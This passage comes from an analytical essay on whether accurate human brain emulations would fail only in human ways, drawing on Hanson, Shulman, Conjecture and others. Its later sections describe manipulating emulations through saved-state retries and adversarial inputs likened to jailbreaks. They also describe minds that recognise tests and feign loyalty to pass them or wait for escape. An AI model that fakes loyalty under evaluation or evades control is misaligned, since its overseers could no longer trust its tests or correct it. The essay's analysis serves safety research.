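Even with a complete emulation, developers would be tempted to take shortcuts, because it would be expensive to run. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain would take one to three petabytes of memory. A leading AI chip in 2025 held 288 gigabytes, so storing the emulation alone would take roughly 3,500 to 10,400 chips. A developer could instead train a much smaller network to imitate the emulation's behaviour, a technique called distillation.

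A distilled copy would do what the emulated person does, but not necessarily for the same reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues compare an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The language model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. A true emulation would remember the event or say that it didn't. A distilled copy could have the same problem with values. If the training data never showed the person being offered a bribe, the copy would have to guess how they would respond.

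Distillation need not be as inaccurate as the diary suggests. Developers could ask an emulation as many questions as they liked, including questions about bribes, and train the copy to match the emulation's neural activity as well as its words, which should produce a much better imitation. But it is far easier to match someone's next few seconds of behaviour than to match how their opinions would change over a year, and training data for the latter would take much longer to collect.

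The copy would also be an ordinary trained network. It could learn to recognize the requests its original refuses by some accidental feature, and then comply when that feature is missing, just as image classifiers came to rely on faint textures. Meaningless strings might make the copy comply even if they had no effect on the emulation. Language models are already something like distilled copies of the millions of people whose writing they learned from. A copy of one carefully chosen person would learn from better material, but it would lose most of what is supposed to make emulation safer.

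### Would anyone notice a change of values?

A reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked whether an increasingly inaccurate human upload would lose its abilities or its good values first. Faulty emulations would mostly be harmless if their abilities went first, because they would be obviously confused, but the fault could stay hidden if their values went first. Human brains can fail in either order. Alzheimer's disease usually impairs memory early, while frontotemporal dementia often changes behavior first.

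Interviews would be a poor test, because an emulation with a fault like EVR's would probably still discuss moral dilemmas well. It might sincerely believe that it still cared as much as ever. Testers would have to watch what it did when honesty or kindness were against its interests, ideally without its knowledge.

Testers would also need to know how the original person behaved. Suppose she takes 2% of her opportunities to lie for personal gain and her emulation takes 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, testers would need to observe about 1,140 opportunities for each of them. They could restart the emulation from the same saved state and run it through thousands of staged temptations. But they couldn't do that with a person, and they couldn't collect more data on her once the scan had destroyed her brain. Even if they measured the emulation's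 rate exactly, they would need to have observed her at several hundred such opportunities before the scan.

Friends and relatives could help detect an inaccurate emulation, because they know how the person behaves when it matters. They are often the first to notice frontotemporal dementia, but it may take them months or years to be sure. They would also expect someone who had just woken up inside a computer to seem a little different, so they might mistake a fault in the copy for shock.

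Testers could in principle record the person's brain while she made difficult choices, then give the emulation the same choices and compare the activity. This comparison might miss a fault spread thinly over the whole brain, because scanners that cover a whole living human brain can't distinguish single neurons, and electrodes that record single neurons reach only tiny regions in a few patients.

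Emulations of animals would be easier to test than emulations of people. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that people who know a particular animal should be able to recognise its emulation. Researchers could train a mouse, record its habits for months, emulate it, and check whether the emulation preferred the same companions and took the same risks. They could also build a second emulation with a deliberate error, such as synapses that strengthen 5% too easily, and give both to testers who didn't know which was which. If the testers couldn't identify the flawed emulation, nobody should trust the same methods to certify an emulation of a person.

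## Would an accurate brain emulation fail only in familiar human ways?

Suppose engineers solve all these problems and make a perfect emulation of Ruth, a hospital pharmacist who has never stolen a pill or taken a bribe. It responds to any signals as her own brain would, apart from the small random differences any brain shows from moment to moment. The argument's third premise looks safest here, because an error-free copy of Ruth ought to fail only as Ruth might.

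### The same mechanism

Ruth's mistakes come from how her brain handles the signals that reach it, so an emulation that handles those signals the same way will make the same mistakes. It will fall for the question about Moses and the ark, and it will want to help a caller who claims to be a locked-out colleague.

Human-like writing doesn't justify the same conclusion about a language model. Pre-training only rewards the model for matching human text, and very different mechanisms can produce the same matches. For example, doubling gives the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. These are also the largest numbers of pieces you can get by marking one to five points on the edge of a disc and cutting along a straight line between every pair. Someone who had seen only these five numbers could not tell which rule produced them, but a sixth point gives at most 31 pieces, not 32. A trained system may likewise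 have learned the wrong rule, and it will go wrong on the first input where the two rules differ. An emulation copies the rule itself, so it should agree with the original brain even on inputs that nobody has tested.

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* explains why human-like mistakes are worth having. Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposes software that reproduces the steps of human reasoning but, unlike a brain emulation, doesn't model neurons. Engineers would keep the parts they don't understand to a minimum. When in doubt, the system should fall back on "human-like failure modes" rather than unpredictable behaviour. Conjecture argues that we know from long experience in which conditions people do tolerably well. It doesn't claim that people are inherently safe, or that human thinking would hold up in extremely strange conditions.

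Hospitals know from experience that pharmacists get tired, misread labels and occasionally steal opioids, so they lock the drug cabinet, count the stock and have a second person check each dangerous dose. They didn't need a theory of the brain to develop these controls. But the controls are designed for staff with ordinary human abilities, and Conjecture says the same of laws and regulations in general. Its proposal therefore depends on keeping a system's abilities at about the human level. One commenter objected that people have not even learned to build companies whose leaders behave well. Another replied that food and medicine are much better than they were in Victorian times.

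### A familiar mind in unfamiliar conditions

The same mechanism produces the same mistakes only if it receives the same inputs. An accurate emulation of Ruth does what she would do in its situation, but nobody has ever been in that situation, so we may not know what she would do.

A brain constantly receives signals from the skin, heart and gut, and Gizmodo points out that an emulated brain would need a simulated body and surroundings to work properly. Experiments on people hint at what might happen if the simulation were poor. In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie on a bed all day wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. Many saw things that weren't there, and few lasted more than two or three days. Recorded talks about ghosts and telepathy also changed their opinions more than they changed those of students in normal conditions. Someone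 who wanted to change an emulation's opinions might therefore start by reducing its sensory input.

But losing the use of one's body isn't always unbearable. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can move little except their eyes. Of the 65 whose answers they analysed, 47 said they were happy. These people, like the students, still had beating hearts and hormones in their blood, so we can't learn much from either group about a mind with no bodily signals, or with signals that a programmer had simplified.

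Speed could cut an emulation off from other people. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future society where the typical emulation thinks a thousand times as fast as a person. At that speed, a human friend who took five seconds to answer would seem to take 83 minutes, and the friend's eight hours of sleep would seem to last eleven months.

The first emulations would probably be much slower. A detailed simulation of neurons has to advance in steps of about a tenth of a millisecond, and its chips have to exchange results between steps. At a thousand times human speed, each step could take only a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, and one emulation might need 20,000 chips, so they would have little time to exchange results. A few times human speed is more realistic. At five times human speed, the friend's night would seem to the emulation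 to last 40 hours.

Isolated crews are the closest human comparison to an emulation. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow, with long delays on their messages to the outside. All of them finished, though some slept badly and one had symptoms of depression for much of the time. An emulation might well be bored and lonely too, but the crew had one another for company and knew when they would get out.

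A brain emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience three centuries in less than four months. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, so we don't know what three centuries of experience would do to someone's values, even in a brain that never aged. Hanson expects that within a few centuries of subjective time, emulated minds would become too inflexible to compete.

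Nobody has met a copy of themselves either. Identical twins share their genes but not their memories, whereas two copies of Ruth would both remember marrying the same man. Hanson expects copies to trust one another more than twins do. They might work together pleasantly, but they would be less useful to the hospital for checking each other's work. If two pharmacists each miss one wrong dose in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about one wrong dose in 10,000. Two copies of Ruth in the same state would tend to miss the same doses, so both would miss close to one in a hundred.

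We have more human evidence about power. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had volunteers play a game in which a leader divided money between themselves and their followers. Leaders enriched themselves at the group's expense more often when they had more followers and more freedom to choose. In a second experiment, honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. We should therefore expect some trustworthy people to become less trustworthy as powerful emulations. It is harder to say how much less, because no human ruler has been able to gain supporters by copying himself, go without sleep, or live indefinitely.

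Emulated people would probably not be typical people. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the thousand most productive individuals, who would be about as exceptional as heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. His colleague Bryan Caplan, who complained in Econlib (2016) that the book's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous", argues in Bet On It that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. He thinks most emulations would effectively be slaves with "little human personality". If either is right, what we know about ordinary people would be a poor guide to how emulations would fail.

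### Save, retry, search

Ruth can remember a suspicious caller and check with a colleague, and nobody can rehearse on her in secret. Someone with the file of her emulation can remove all these protections.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, in which one person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish that only he can provide and that he is free to withhold. An emulation could depend in this way on whoever runs its computer, for its surroundings and even for its next thought. Chomanski compares it to a very small child, except that its dependence might last for its whole existence. He also quotes Anders Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulation's mental states, or copy it without its knowledge.

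Saved states would make persuasion much easier. Suppose a criminal wants Ruth to hand over a drug, and he has to win five concessions in a row, such as getting her to stay on the line and then to look up a patient's record. Any story he tries has a one in ten chance of winning the next concession. He would win all five only once in 100,000 attempts, and the real Ruth would call the police long before that. With an emulation, he can save its state after each concession and return to that point whenever the next story fails. He needs about ten tries for each concession, or fifty in all, and the emulation remembers only the ones that worked. He can practise on a stolen copy and then use the five successful stories on another copy that guards a real pharmacy, or on Ruth herself.

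An attacker with the file could also use gradients to search for an input that makes the emulation fail, as with a language model. Gradients are harder to calculate for neurons, because strengthening a signal often changes nothing until the neuron suddenly fires. Researchers who train artificial networks of such neurons already get around this by replacing the jump with a smooth slope. The method would probably work better for the next second of thought than for the next day, since small differences in brain activity can grow. An attacker could also bypass the eyes and send signals straight into the emulated nerves, including patterns that no real scene could produce.

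Suppose such a search found a flickering pattern that made the emulation unlock the cabinet for a poisoner, much as a meaningless suffix can jailbreak a language model. Because the emulation is accurate, the living Ruth would have the same weakness, at least if the pattern could reach her brain through her eyes. She would have had it throughout the years when she refused bribes, and it would be odd to conclude that she had never objected to poisoning people. A system could therefore hold human values as firmly as people do and still fail in a way that no one has seen in a person.

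Nobody knows whether such a pattern exists, because the experiments with altered pictures did not test what people were willing to do. We can more safely predict that the criminal's stories would work, because fraudsters already succeed without saved states.

Cost would limit attackers at first. Suppose an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run, a plausible figure for the first ones, and each attempt to win a concession takes two minutes. A criminal who had to start again after every refusal would spend about $150 million on computing. If he could resume from saved states instead, he would spend about $67,000.

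Someone who could steal computing time could run an emulation without paying for it. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but more likely to destabilise international politics if thieves can easily take it. Publishing the software would make emulation safer if the computers were secure, but might make it more dangerous if they were not. Eckersley and Sandberg leaned towards the hopeful view and tentatively recommended openness. The attack on Hugging Face makes it harder to assume that security will be good.

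Defenders could use the same methods as attackers to find stories and patterns that work on Ruth's emulation, then show them to it so that it learns to recognise them. But each lesson would change it a little, and after enough of them it would no longer be an accurate copy of Ruth. Chomanski favours competing institutions over a single central one, because an emulation depends less on any one host if it can get what it needs from several. But each additional host that keeps a copy is another place someone could steal it from.

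### Selecting and editing for loyalty

An emulation's owners could change it more than a thief could. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an employer could save an emulation at its most alert, copy that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Many people would try to escape such a job, so employers would do better with emulations that accept deletion for the sake of the group, and competition could fill the economy with them. Shulman calls a group of such copies a superorganism. He thinks some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

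This arrangement has a safety advantage. An employer could learn a saved state's loyalties by staging situations and inspecting its software. If each copy then worked only briefly, its values would have little time to drift, and every new copy would be as honest as the one before.

But staged situations also favour emulations that recognise a test. Suppose an employer tries 1,000 altered versions of a mind, of which 50 are loyal and pass. If one in ten of the other 950 suspects a test and behaves well for that reason, 95 disloyal versions will also pass, making up about two thirds of those that pass. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional spells in simulations that they can't tell from reality. He thinks they would then suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happened, and be especially loyal at such times. That would work until an emulation found proof that it was in the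 real world.

Hanson also doubts that selection for loyalty would go as far as Shulman expects. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams, so selecting for more loyalty would probably reduce other traits, such as mental agility. An employer who kept returning to one saved state would also lose much of what different copies had learned in different jobs. Hanson thinks ordinary property rights and contracts could bring most of the same gains, because an emulation could agree to the terms before anyone copied it. These rights and contracts would protect emulations only if courts treated them as people, and Caplan thinks most humans would not see them that way.

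Editing could take an emulation further from its original. An employer could alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expects most of these experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but the employer could delete the failures and keep the few that worked better. If an edit raised productivity but also made insanity or a change of values more likely, competition could force others to adopt it. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". An edited emulation is no longer an accurate copy, so its failures would not strictly contradict the third premise, but the premise would then not apply to the emulations that people actually used.

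Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma and must ensure she won't turn against humanity. The company deceives her into thinking she has escaped, and watches whether she takes the chance to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company wrongs Emma, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and destruction. To the defence that the company could compensate her with a great deal of pleasure, they reply with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose.

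Emma is not a forecast. The company makes her by blending the scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't an accurate copy of anyone. But Ruth's owners would have similar reasons to test her, since they couldn't know from her old life how she would behave in her new one. If she found out about the tests, she might fail in a very human and possibly dangerous way, by pretending to be loyal while waiting for a chance to escape, as a prisoner might.

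### Is a person or a model easier to trust?

Salamon calls emulations a "relatively known quantity" compared with other AI systems, because they would have our values. She also thinks they could provide more time to design safer AI. If one project were four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations ran a thousand times as fast as people, the emulations would have four thousand subjective years for this work. At five times human speed, they would have only twenty.

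As Conjecture explains, people who trust emulations trust the process that makes them, because an emulation should act as the original person would. The emulation itself remains a black box. Sceptics reply that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model. They add that by the time anyone emulates a person, developers will have put far more effort into designing and testing models than anyone has put into the person.

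Activation capping and the early warning from GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature support the sceptics. Researchers might develop similar methods for an emulation, since its software could record every neuron. But they would have to do so with very few subjects and at great expense, and every experiment could harm someone. Better access to models' internals also hasn't made the models trustworthy so far, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

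Ruth, on the other hand, has a twenty-year record of good conduct, much of it from times when she had no reason to think anyone was watching. A model's record is shorter, and part of it comes from tests that the model may have recognised as tests. But Ruth built her whole record while living as one person at normal speed, whereas developers can test a model under the conditions it will work in, including as thousands of copies. Her record is therefore good evidence about an emulation that lives much as she did. The more the emulation's life differs from hers, the more its owners would have to rely on tests, and language models are easier to test than emulations.

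Other critics doubt that working like a person gives much assurance of safety. A commenter on Conjecture's proposal wrote, "We have never made a safe human." Salamon illustrated the drawback of human values with a picture of marching soldiers. Shulman points out that copies of a saved state could staff a whole army, police force and civil service, and that they could uphold a liberal constitution or create a permanent tyranny. Tyrants have always needed help from people who might refuse, as a few men did in the police battalion Browning studied. If every policeman is a copy of the same man in the same state, probably either all of them will refuse or none will.

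The third premise is most plausible for an emulation that lives as much like a person as possible, with a good simulated body, normal speed, colleagues who are not its copies, and no saved states that anyone can tamper with. But at $40,000 an hour, such an emulation would cost several hundred times as much as a pharmacist doing the same work. Few people would pay that much, and those who did would have strong reasons to speed it up, copy it or edit it.
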